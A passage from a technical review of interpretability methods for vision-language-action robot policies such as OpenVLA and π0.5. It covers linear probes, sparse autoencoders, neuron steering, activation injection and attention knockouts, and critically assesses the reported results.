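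Replacing an input with an average image still gives the policy something it would never see in use. Kim and Park repeated the analysis with grey, blurred and noisy images, and the rankings mostly agreed, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. The sizes of the scores varied more, so Kim and Park advise relying on the rankings. They also defined the phases from a single successful run of each task, and a policy that succeeds in another way might need its inputs at different times.

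All the tests in this section examine only the network's inputs and outputs. If a robot fetches the soup when someone asks for milk, information about the word "milk" may have been lost in the first few layers, or it may still be present in the last layer without affecting the motion. The arm does the same thing in both cases, so an auditor needs the network's activations to tell them apart. The difference matters because a developer would have to fix each case differently.

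## Reading a policy's internal activations

An auditor with access to the policy's weights can record its activations to look for a trace of the word "milk" inside the network. Each activation in OpenVLA contains 4,096 unlabeled numbers, so the auditor first needs a way to find out what they represent.

### Linear probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known quantity from activations. To build one for this case, the auditor runs the policy many times with each instruction, records the activations at one layer, and labels each recording "milk" or "soup". A linear probe then computes

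$$\hat p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight per coordinate, $b$ is an offset, and $\hat p$ is the estimated probability that the instruction was "milk". Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to fit the labels and leaves the policy alone.

Suppose an activation has only two coordinates, and training gives $w = (1.5, 0.5)$ and $b = -1$. For $h = (2, -1)$, the sum is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probe gives "milk" a probability of 0.82. For $h = (0.2, 0.6)$, the sum is −0.4 and the probability of "milk" is 0.40, so the probe predicts "soup".

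For a quantity such as the height of the gripper, the probe outputs $w \cdot h + b$ directly. The usual score is $R^2$, the share of the quantity's variation that the probe accounts for. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average. The auditor has to test the probe on rollouts it was not trained on, because neighbouring frames of one rollout are nearly identical, so a probe could otherwise score well by recognising the rollout.

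### State transitions in OpenVLA

Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, used probes to ask whether the policy's activations contain information about what will happen next. They took 400 LIBERO episodes, 100 from each suite. For each moment $t$ they averaged the vectors that represent the camera image before OpenVLA's layers process it, and called the result $e_t$. The probe had to predict how this average would change over the next $K$ steps:

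$$\Delta e_{t \to t+K} = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

They chose the change as the target because consecutive images are so similar that predicting $e_{t+1}$ itself would be trivial. These are the best test scores ($R^2$) for each suite:

| Suite | 1 step ahead | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| LIBERO-Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
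| LIBERO-Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The scores rise with the horizon because the change over a single step is small and mostly noise. The middle layers generally gave better predictions than the late ones.

A probe might predict the change using only the current image, so the team also trained probes on the averaged image vector $e_t$ alone. Probes with access to activations did better in all 16 comparisons, though in 12 of these the best probe also received $e_t$. OpenVLA's layers therefore add something useful for prediction that the probes could not get from $e_t$. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA showed little sign of this, and activations from versions fine-tuned on LIBERO had a smaller advantage over $e_t$ than the original's did.

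Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model. A world model would usually also predict what would happen if the robot acted differently, but these probes learned only from what actually happened next. When the arm is descending over the soup, the task and the stage it has reached largely determine what happens in the next second, so a policy that had memorised its motions could give a similar result. The team also averaged over the image, so the probe can't show which object OpenVLA predicts will move.

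### Information that the policy may not use

A probe shows that information is available at some layer, but the later layers may ignore it. Grant and colleagues report that probes on the late layers of all five VLAs they studied identified the category of prompt (correct, empty, negated and so on) with more than 99% accuracy. The five included OpenVLA-OFT, which hardly needed an instruction to complete LIBERO-Object tasks. (Their detailed results give a prompt-category score only for π0.5, 99.3%. For OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5, they list scores for identifying the task.)

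The prompt test is also easy to pass. An empty instruction and a full sentence put different tokens into the network, so a probe can tell them apart even if the policy hasn't encoded what the sentence means. Another research group had attributed π0.5's failures with moved objects to drift in its image encoder. Grant and colleagues reply that their probes found the policy's grounding intact, and they therefore place the fault later, in the action pathway. But a probe that identifies the type of prompt doesn't show that the policy has connected "milk" to the right carton.

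Probing an untrained copy of a network helps to show how much of a probe's score comes from the inputs. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, probed π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. They report AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a frame where some fact is true higher than one where it is false. In the backbone, the median was 0.998 for the trained policy and 0.87 for an untrained copy, because the copy received the same images and joint readings. In the action expert, the median was at least 0.997 for the trained policy and 0.51, about chance, for the untrained copy. A high score in the action expert is therefore much better evidence that the policy has learned something than a high score in the backbone.

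To test whether a policy uses what a probe finds, an auditor can remove the probe's direction from the activation while the policy runs:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. Grant and colleagues removed the directions used by probes that predicted π0.5's actions with an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.98, and the rollouts failed. This suggests that the directions matter, but the team doesn't report removing random directions for comparison, so general damage to the activation could explain some of the failures.

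### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find quantities that the auditor thought to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. The SAE rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set.

The set is large because of superposition. A network may represent far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each quantity is spread over several coordinates that it shares with other quantities. The quantities can still be separated if only a few are present at a time.

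An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation $x$, which has $d$ coordinates, into a code of $m$ numbers, with $m$ usually several times larger than $d$. The decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,u_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be fully off. The vector $u_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and has length 1, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly the feature is on. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ and the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are learned along with the directions. Training minimises

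$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active. The penalty uses a sum because it changes smoothly and pushes weak features to zero. Penalising the number of active features would be more natural, but that number changes in jumps, and training works by small adjustments. The length of each $u_i$ is fixed because the SAE could otherwise halve every $f_i$ and double every $u_i$, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest values in the code, often 64.

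Here is a toy case with two coordinates and three features:

$$u_1 = (1, 0), \qquad u_2 = (-0.6, 0.8), \qquad u_3 = (-0.6, -0.8)$$

In this example, the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction, and all offsets are zero. For $x = (-1.1, 1.7)$, the three dot products are −1.1, 2.02 and −0.70. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which gives the code $(0, 2.02, 0)$. The reconstruction is 2.02 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.212, 1.616), with a squared error of 0.0196. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the penalty adds 0.0202.

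Neither coordinate would have been enough by itself. A first coordinate of −1.2 could come from feature 2 or feature 3 at a strength of 2, but the code distinguishes them. The method does depend on sparsity. If features 1 and 2 are both on at a strength of 1, the activation is (0.4, 0.8), and this encoder assigns each a strength of only 0.4.

### How a feature gets a name

Training produces directions without names, and people usually name one by collecting the moments when the feature is most active and looking for what they have in common. If feature 2 peaks in frames where the gripper is just above the can, someone might name it "about to grasp the soup".

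In robot data, many other labels would fit the frames where the feature is active. In those frames, the gripper is also low, open, near the centre of the table and about two seconds into the rollout. The feature could follow any of these, and an auditor can only tell which by using rollouts in which they don't coincide, such as one where the arm descends over an empty spot.

Researchers who study language models can also get a clue to what a feature represents from the words it makes more likely. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* that this doesn't carry over to VLAs, whose outputs are motor commands. Testing whether a feature's name is right requires whole rollouts.

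### Averaging over positions

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy processes different information at its image, word and action positions. An activation at an image patch may contain information about a can, one at a word may contain the goal, and one at an action position may relate to a movement a few steps ahead. To save computation, some researchers average the activations over positions before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on them.

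Suppose two action positions have the activations (1, 2) and (−1, 2), where the first coordinate encodes movement to the right or left. Their average is (0, 2). An SAE can reconstruct that average perfectly, but if the program copies it back to both positions, both lose the sideways part of the movement.

Grant and colleagues tested this by replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction while the policy ran. When activations were averaged over π0.5's 50 action positions, mean success on the four LIBERO suites fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.05. An SAE applied to each position separately kept success at 81.3%. The low error is probably a poor measure of the damage, because the averaging SAE had to reconstruct only the average of the 50 vectors.

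The effect was very different in other policies:

| Policy | Normal success | SAE on each position | SAE on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (action expert) | 89.9% | 81.3% | 3.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4% | 80.1% | 7.3% |
| X-VLA | 95.2% | 50.6% | 80.4% |
| SmolVLA (action expert) | 67.3% | 67.2% | 66.4% |
| GR00T N1.5 (action generator) | 83.9% | 80.0% | 82.6% |

Whether to average also depends on the layer and on what the auditor wants to preserve. In π0.5's backbone, the success rate was 60% to 85% with averaging in the last four layers, but zero with averaging in the first thirteen. Averaging did little harm to X-VLA's rollouts, but an averaging SAE destroyed almost all of the signal that carries the instruction.

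Training an SAE to give neighbouring moments similar codes can lower a policy's success rate. Grant and colleagues tried this method, which others had used on text. On π0.5, the similarity between neighbouring codes rose from 0.86 to 0.997 (1 means identical direction), but success fell to 71.5% because the codes no longer distinguished one phase of the movement from the next. On the other four policies, success was also lower than with the ordinary per-position SAE.

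### Writing a reconstruction back

The results above come from replacement, where the SAE's output takes the place of the original activation. Everything the SAE failed to capture is lost. The alternative is a residual write-back, which adds only the change that the auditor made to the code:

$$h' = h + D(z') - D(z)$$

Here $D$ is the decoder, $z$ the original code and $z'$ the edited one. Grant and colleagues found that this method raised success with averaging SAEs from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T N1.5 and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA. They did not try it on π0.5.

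If the code is unedited, $z'$ equals $z$ and the activation does not change. A high success rate then shows that the write-back does no harm, but not that the SAE kept the information the policy needs. The figures also conflict. Averaging with replacement scored 2.0% on GR00T in this comparison but 82.6% in the table, where the average over 16 layers is almost as high as normal success. X-VLA has a similar gap. Until someone explains these gaps, the result for π0.5 is much safer to rely on than the apparent tolerance of GR00T and X-VLA.

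Replacing a policy's activations with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction can break the policy even when the activations aren't averaged. Jin and colleagues trained SAEs on each position of OpenVLA separately. At layer 16, the reconstruction accounted for 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but the robot failed every task when it was used. At layer 31, the last, the reconstruction accounted for 99.5% of the variance, and the success rate fell from 68.0% to 34.8%. With its activations replaced, π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of attempts at every layer they tried.

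They attribute the difference to OpenVLA's action tokens. A small error can push the network's choice into a neighbouring bin, and each of the seven tokens depends on the ones before it. Most of the failed robots ended up barely moving, so the camera image stayed the same and the policy kept repeating its near-zero command. Grant and colleagues found the same problem with OpenVLA, and it disappeared with OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous values.

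The 99.9% may also overstate how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that two of OpenVLA's positions have activations with far larger norms than the rest, and excluded them. Their SAE for layer 20, trained on LIBERO-Spatial, left 19.5% of the variance unexplained. If large activations at a few positions make up most of the variance, an SAE can score almost perfectly by reconstructing those well, even if it reconstructs the others poorly. An auditor should therefore check how the robot behaves when the reconstruction replaces the original activations before relying on the score.

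### Do VLAs learn general features?

SAE features are most useful to an auditor if they keep the same meaning in new situations. In 2026, Swann and colleagues trained SAEs on π0.5 and OpenVLA and found features that people could interpret and use to steer the robot. But they concluded that most features were memorised, meaning active only in a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues, who dispute this conclusion, report that Swann's team classed at most one feature in ten as general, and fewer than one in 200 on OpenVLA.

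The two groups worked differently at nearly every step:

| Step | Swann and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the SAE | Average over all positions in a frame | Each position separately |
| Finding general features | A classifier that uses statistics of when each feature is active | A name that still fits in new episodes |
| Naming | A person compares the feature's activity with video | A fixed rule chooses from a list of concepts |
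| Check on the name | No test on further episodes, by Ahmed and colleagues' account | Repeat the rule on held-out episodes |

Ahmed and colleagues call their method MIND. They fix a list of concepts before examining any activations. Some concepts describe the current state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the policy's next action, such as "gripper closing next". The simulator labels every frame with the concepts that are true in it. A feature counts as active when its value exceeds a set fraction of its highest recorded value. They test fractions of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

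For each feature and concept, the rule computes two numbers:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap X|}{|X|}$$

$F$ is the set of moments when the feature is active, and $X$ is the set of moments when the concept is true. A name needs a precision of at least 0.9, a recall of at least 0.05 and at least 50 activations. If several names qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall.

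Suppose a feature is active in 200 frames, and the gripper is about to close in 188 of those and in 1,600 frames overall. The label "gripper closing next" then has a precision of 0.94 and a recall of about 0.12, so it qualifies. If the gripper is near the soup in only 150 of the 200 frames, the label "gripper near the soup" has a precision of 0.75 and fails.

The name must then pass the same thresholds on held-out episodes. The feature has to be active in at least five of these episodes, and no single episode may supply more than half of its activations. For OpenVLA, the team trained the SAEs and chose the names on nine tasks per suite, each from 12 starting states. They tested the names on eight new starting states and on a tenth task.

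In each OpenVLA suite, 15 to 31 features kept their action names in the new starting states, and 13 to 28 kept their state names. The same rule produced no names for individual neurons, raw coordinates, random directions or an SAE trained on an untrained copy of OpenVLA, or when the labels were shuffled. For π0.5, the SAEs covered 42 to 53 concepts per task, compared with 13 to 16 for raw coordinates. On OpenVLA, two SAEs with different random initializations shared more than 80% of their named features.

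This is good evidence that general features exist and that an automatic rule can find them, but it doesn't show that they are common. OpenVLA's SAE has 16,384 features, and even the highest counts add up to only 59 whose names held up, or fewer than one in 270. That is no higher than the share Swann's team called general, so the count doesn't refute the earlier estimate. The remaining features aren't necessarily memorised, because they may respond to something that wasn't on the list of concepts.

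Ahmed and colleagues attribute the earlier result to averaging and to naming features by hand, but they didn't test either explanation directly. They could have done so by applying their naming rule to an SAE trained on averaged activations. Grant and colleagues' results make averaging a plausible cause on π0.5, since they show how much information it can destroy.

The tests of generality were also fairly narrow. OpenVLA's new task came from the same suite, and π0.5's test used the same tasks with the objects in new places. In a harder test by Grant and colleagues, an SAE trained on X-VLA's activations in LIBERO accounted for 99% of the variance there, but only 34%, and none in deeper layers, when X-VLA controlled a different simulated robot.

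A feature that stays off doesn't show that the policy has failed to register the named concept. A name requires a recall of only 0.05, so a feature named "bowl grasped" could be off in 95% of the frames where the robot holds the bowl. On the real robot, probes found every concept on the list, including those for which the SAE had no named feature. The same caution applies to MIND's failure alarm, which uses these features and treats inactive ones as part of its explanation.

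### Clamping a named feature

Precision and recall establish only that a feature correlates with its name. To further test names that describe actions, Ahmed and colleagues clamped one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded value throughout a rollout and measured how often the arm moved in the named direction. The OpenVLA rollouts used the task that no part of MIND had seen, with six to eight starting states per suite.

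| Feature clamped | Share of steps in the named direction, no clamp | With the clamp | With other features clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, forward or back (+x), LIBERO-Goal | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| OpenVLA, up, LIBERO-Object | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| OpenVLA, down, LIBERO-Spatial | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| π0.5, same axis (+x) | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

On OpenVLA, the clamp raised the share to at least 0.92 for 12 of 14 motions. The other two were downward motions, and their share reached 1.00 when the team combined all the features named for moving down. Where the team measured distance, the clamp moved the arm 5 to 22 cm within 20 steps. If no name for a motion had passed the rule, the team clamped the closest match, so a successful clamp doesn't always confirm a name that passed.

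In π0.5, the feature named for +x moved the arm towards −x. Other features pushed the arm towards +x, but most of them were labelled −x, with precisions too low to pass the naming rule. Clamping one of these raised the share of +x steps to 100% and lowered task success from 100% to 0%.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the feature's name still identifies the right quantity, and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its actions. Directions from ordinary probes, trained with labels, also pointed the wrong way. Because a feature can predict a movement with a precision above 0.9 while pushing against it, auditors need to test both what a feature predicts and what it does.

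The clamp also holds the feature at a higher value than any the team recorded, so the arm's response may not be typical. The team used clamping to test only the names that describe actions, so the only evidence for names such as "bowl grasped" is correlation.

### Starting from events in the motion

MIND can only name a feature from its list. Jin and colleagues avoid a list by starting from the robot's motion. Their program finds the fewest points on the gripper's path that can be joined by straight lines while keeping those lines within a chosen distance of the path. These points tend to fall where the motion changes, such as at the bottom of a reach.

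The program then groups similar points from different rollouts of a task, using the camera images, the robot's state and how far the task has progressed. Only groups that appear in at least half of the rollouts count as events. A vision-language model can describe each event in words, but these descriptions don't affect the scores.

To score a feature, the program subtracts the average from its activity in a short window around each event, then compares the resulting shape with three templates: a brief pulse, a step up and a step down. If a feature's values around a grasp are 0, 0, 1, 1, subtracting the average gives −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, which matches a step up. A feature that stays constant, for example at 5, becomes all zeros and scores zero, however strong it is.

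This ranking is useful for choosing which features to test. On OpenVLA, altering its top-ranked features lowered task success, and the effects were stronger than for features ranked by average activity or chosen at random. On π0.5, altering single features in the backbone had very little effect, while in the action expert almost every ranking except the random one picked features that made the policy fail when altered. If altering nearly any active feature can make the robot fail, a failed rollout is poor evidence that a particular feature relates to a particular event.

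The method also misses events that don't change the gripper's path. If the can slips while the arm keeps moving smoothly, the program may find no event. Jin and colleagues suggest adding signals from contact, force and the motion of objects.

### Quantities that need several directions

A standard SAE gives each feature one direction and one strength. This suits a fact such as "gripper closed", but the gripper's position above the table needs at least two numbers, and its orientation is an angle that repeats after a full turn.

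An SAE's sparsity penalty can split a quantity such as position across many features. Suppose one feature represents "right" and another "forward", and the activation for some position is 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. The penalty is proportional to their sum, 1.4. A single feature aligned with that activation would have a strength of 1.0, so training favours it if the position is common enough. The SAE may learn many features that each cover a small part of the table. Each would be active in only a few scenes and could look memorised, even if the policy represents position in a general way.

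A multi-dimensional featurizer groups several directions into one feature:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{g} U_g\, z_g, \qquad \text{penalty} = \lambda \sum_g \lVert z_g \rVert$$

Here $U_g$ holds the directions of group $g$, and $z_g$ is a short list of numbers, such as a position. Only a few groups are active at a time. If the directions in a group are at right angles, the penalty depends on the length of $z_g$, not on which way it points. The position above has a penalty of 1.0 without a special feature, so dividing the table into pieces does not lower the penalty.

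Some results from ordinary SAEs suggest that such grouping could help. MIND used 4,425 named features on π0.5 for 31 concepts, an average of more than 140 each. For OpenVLA's downward motions, a combination of features worked much better than any single one. Neither result shows that the features in a group form one continuous quantity. To test that, an auditor could move the activation gradually through the group's directions and check whether the gripper moves gradually too.

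## Changing a policy's activations to find causes

Pushing an activation and watching the gripper can show that information in a layer affects the motion, whereas a probe shows only that the information is there. But filling a layer with random numbers will also change how a robot behaves. An auditor therefore needs to compare the results with runs from the same starting states that have no intervention, and with runs that push the activation equally far in a random direction. If a random push slows the arm as much as a push along a direction labelled "slow", the label doesn't explain the slowing. As with altered inputs, the runs should be complete rollouts.

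### Amplifying words inside the network

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for words that still influence a network trained to output only motor commands. They examined the feed-forward network, the part of each transformer layer that transforms each position's vector separately. Its output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

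$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, w_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one position, $w_i$ is the fixed vector of neuron $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is how active that neuron is. A language model chooses its next token by comparing its final vector with every token in its vocabulary. Each $w_i$ has as many entries as that final vector, so the team could compare it with the vocabulary in the same way and list the tokens it favours. In π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, one neuron's list included "slow", "slowest" and "calmer".

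This method needs no extra training data, unlike a sparse autoencoder. In a sample of neurons from π0, recognisable themes were about as common as in the vision-language model it was built on, so robot training had apparently not erased them.

To steer the robot, the team chose a group $S$ of neurons with related words and held each at a fixed strength $\alpha$:

$$\tilde f_i(x) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } i \in S \\ f_i(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

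If a neuron's activity would have been 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 10, the layer's output gains $9.7\,w_i$.

They first tried this on OpenVLA in LIBERO-Long, with "fast" and "slow" groups of 10 or 20 neurons and ten rollouts per task for each setting. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average with the fast groups than with the slow ones. The standardised difference ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, so the effect was slightly reversed in at least one setting. Comparing fast with slow also doesn't show how either differs from the unsteered policy.

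For the word "up", neurons from the later half of OpenVLA moved the gripper about twelve times as far along the measured axis as neurons from the earlier half. This suggests that words about motion have most of their influence in the later layers.

The team then fine-tuned π0-FAST for a real UR5 arm. In 75 demonstrations, operators carried a toy penguin to a basket at a low, medium or high height, but the instruction never mentioned height. In another 120 demonstrations, they moved a toy seal onto a plate at three speeds. Steering with six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten rollouts, and steering with six "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. The "high" and "fast" groups had little effect, perhaps because the policy's normal motion was already high and fast. Steering with six random neurons also had little effect. Adding words such as "low" to the instruction changed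 the motion less than steering did.

The height test used complete rollouts, but in the speed test the arm executed only the unsteered actions while all versions of the policy processed the same images. The result therefore shows that the steered policy proposed smaller movements, but not that it would have delivered the seal slowly. The "slow" group also included neurons chosen for the word "safe", so either idea could have caused the smaller movements. Häon and colleagues warn that a group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and an auditor would need task success rates to tell those apart.

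### Linear observers and controllers

Holding neurons at 10 in every situation is crude. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, instead use a linear observer, which is a probe that runs alongside the policy, and a controller that makes the smallest change needed to correct its reading. In the simplest case, with a reading $w \cdot h + b$ and a target $y^*$, the smallest change is

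$$\Delta h = \frac{y^* - (w \cdot h + b)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

With $w = (1.5, 0.5)$, $b = -1$ and $h = (0.2, 0.6)$, the reading is −0.4. To raise it to 1.5, the controller adds (1.9 / 2.5) × (1.5, 0.5) = (1.14, 0.38). If the reading is already right, it adds nothing. Small changes are preferable because they are more likely to keep the activation close to those the policy normally produces.

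Grant and colleagues report that this method changed both how π0.5 grasped and which object it chose on a real robot. The evidence is the robot's behaviour, because the equation guarantees that the reading reaches its target whatever the arm does. A feature's reading can differ from its effect on behaviour. When Ahmed and colleagues clamped features in π0.5, some that predicted a movement correctly pushed the arm the other way.

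### Activation injection

Steering one direction can't easily show whether a policy aims for an object or for the place where that object usually was, because the two go together in the demonstrations. Grant and colleagues tried to separate them by replacing whole activations:

1. Run the policy on task A until it succeeds, and save the activations of the chosen layers at every step.
2. Start task B with its own scene and instruction.
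3. At step $t$, overwrite the activations of each chosen layer $\ell$ with those saved at step $t$ of task A.
4. Let the rest of the network compute the action, execute it, take new images and repeat. If the recording runs out, continue without it.

$$H_t^{B,(\ell)} \leftarrow H_t^{A,(\ell)}, \qquad \ell \in \mathcal{L}_{\text{inject}}$$

In π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 action positions. They then compared the direction of each injected action, $a_t^{\text{inj}}$, with the actions from ordinary runs of A and B:

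$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t^{\text{inj}}, a_t^B)$$

A positive $\Delta_t$ means that the injected action looks more like task A. The override rate leaves out steps where the two similarities differ by no more than 0.05:

$$\text{override rate} = \Pr\big[\Delta_t > 0.05 \;\big|\; |\Delta_t| > 0.05\big]$$

If the similarities are 0.90 to A and 0.30 to B, the step counts towards A. If they are 0.95 and 0.93, perhaps because both tasks begin by lowering the arm, the step is a near-tie and is excluded.

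| Policy | Episodes | Success at task B | Override rate | Rate with near-ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% |

(GR00T's last figure compares the gripper's velocity and covers 180 episodes. By that measure, X-VLA's rate is 52.8%. SmolVLA's figure classifies whole episodes, so it has no near-ties.)

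Near-ties make up only 0.3% of steps for π0.5 but 60% for X-VLA, so X-VLA's 99.8% covers only about 40% of its steps. Excluding near-ties is reasonable if tasks A and B call for the same movement at those steps, but misleading if the injected movement resembles neither task, which also produces near-ties. Injection clearly disrupted X-VLA, since it never completed task B, but the 99.8% is much weaker evidence that it followed task A than it first appears.

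SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments: injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting into its vision-language model gave 25.6%. The first is more comparable to π0.5's 99.6%, but for technical reasons the team replaced only what SmolVLA's feed-forward networks added to the residual stream, whereas in the other VLAs they replaced the whole stream. This smaller injection may partly explain SmolVLA's lower figure.

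As a control, the team gave π0.5 random activations of the same size in 200 episodes. The policy moved more like task A in 45.5% of them, close to the 50% expected by chance, and its success at task B fell from 95% to 30% on LIBERO-Goal and from 92% to zero on LIBERO-Object. Random activations can therefore break the policy without steering it toward task A, and a rate near 50% doesn't mean that a policy half-followed the recording.

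The override rate can also be high when the path differs from the recording. After the team shuffled the recorded steps, 87% of π0.5's episodes still counted as following task A. A comparison of the gripper's whole path favoured task A in 90.7% of episodes on LIBERO-Goal and 86.4% on LIBERO-Spatial, but only 45.8% on LIBERO-Long.

The effect of blending recorded activations into π0.5's live ones grew with the recorded share. At a quarter, the arm followed task A in only 4 of 35 episodes, but success at task B fell from 34 episodes to 19. At half, the arm followed task A in 34 episodes.

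### Trials on a UR10e arm

Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 for a real UR10e arm. They recorded it putting a plush toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one, then injected each recording while the instruction asked for the other task. These are the trials in which the arm performed the recorded task:

| Activations | Recording of blocks, instruction for toy | Recording of toy, instruction for blocks |
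|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 26/26 | 18/26 |
| No injection | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Random, same size | 0/25 | 1/23 |

Counting the eight trials as misses understates the effect, because in those trials the arm also reached for the toy first and went elsewhere only after failing to grip it.

The team then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on nothing, or on another block if one was there. When the team swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues conclude that π0.5's motions are tied to absolute positions in the workspace.

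But π0.5's action expert has 18 layers, and layer 17 is the last. (They number the layers from zero.) Once the recording has overwritten it at every action position, the live images can no longer affect the action. Each flow-matching step moves the chunk by the recorded amount, so the only thing that can differ is the starting noise:

$$\hat A = A_{\text{rec}} + (\varepsilon_{\text{live}} - \varepsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

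Here $A_{\text{rec}}$ is the recorded chunk, and the two $\varepsilon$ terms are the live and recorded noise. The team confirmed in simulation that reusing the recorded noise reproduces the recorded action exactly, and they also reused it on the real arm. The arm was therefore replaying recorded commands, and would have gone to the same place with its cameras covered. Replaying any recording of motor commands should score 50 out of 50 on this test.

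Without injection, the policy reached for the displaced object, which is evidence against the claim that π0.5 always moves to fixed positions, at least for this checkpoint and these distances. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed positions are part of the injected motion.

The simulated trials have a related weakness, because about 1,600 of the 1,968 π0.5 episodes seem to come from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one layout. Task A's object is in the same place as it was during the recording, so these episodes can't show whether the arm is moving to the object or to its recorded position. The team adds that positions might be relative to the scene, and that testing this would require shifting everything in the scene together, which they didn't do.

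Some evidence for fixed positions remains. After the injected recording ended on the real arm, the policy kept repeating fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions. Other researchers' tests with moved objects, described earlier, also produced many failures. Injection itself shows only that the last layers' activations are enough to determine the movement. This matters for security because anyone who can write to those activations can redirect the arm without retraining the policy.

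### Supplying a goal without an instruction

An intervention reveals more when the policy still has to use its cameras. Grant and colleagues managed this by changing activations at the instruction's positions in the vision-language backbone. They replaced the instruction with the same number of uninformative words, such as "the" and "of", which left the policy without a goal. They then added the average difference between activations from the true instruction and from the filler, and counted how often the robot completed the task that the true instruction named:

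| Input | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139/150 | 46/50 | 86/90 | 91/100 | 30/30 |
| Filler | 12/150 | 0/50 | 2/90 | 3/100 | 6/30 |
| Filler with the goal added | 113/150 | 26/50 | 50/90 | 93/100 | 8/30 |
| Filler with a random change | 6/150 | 0/150 | 3/90 | 10/100 | 6/30 |

For π0.5, the change was a single direction added at layer 2 of the backbone. The other policies needed a different change at each position, including image positions in X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT. Differences computed from another task almost never worked.

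On nine of ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, one direction taken from the instruction was enough to select the right task. This is the best evidence in the study that the backbone selects the goal, because the policy still had to locate objects in the live images and work out its own movements. The random change rules out general disturbance as the explanation. The result is also further evidence against the team's claim that object names don't affect where π0.5 goes.

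The added goal came from the same scene, and the policy could already pursue it. The experiment also didn't test that goal against a competing instruction, so an auditor can't yet assume that adding "milk" would override a typed request for soup.

### Attention knockouts

Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, removed connections instead of adding information. In an attention knockout, the auditor stops one group of positions from receiving information from another group through attention and leaves everything else in place. The team blocked the exchange between images and text while the network processed its inputs, or blocked the action positions' access to either one. Each cell gives the success rate over 200 episodes:

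| Policy | Blocked connection | Goal | Spatial | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 96.0% | 98.5% | 99.5% | 93.5% |
| π0.5 | Images with text | 11.5% | 77.0% | 71.5% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | Text to actions | 96.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 39.0% |
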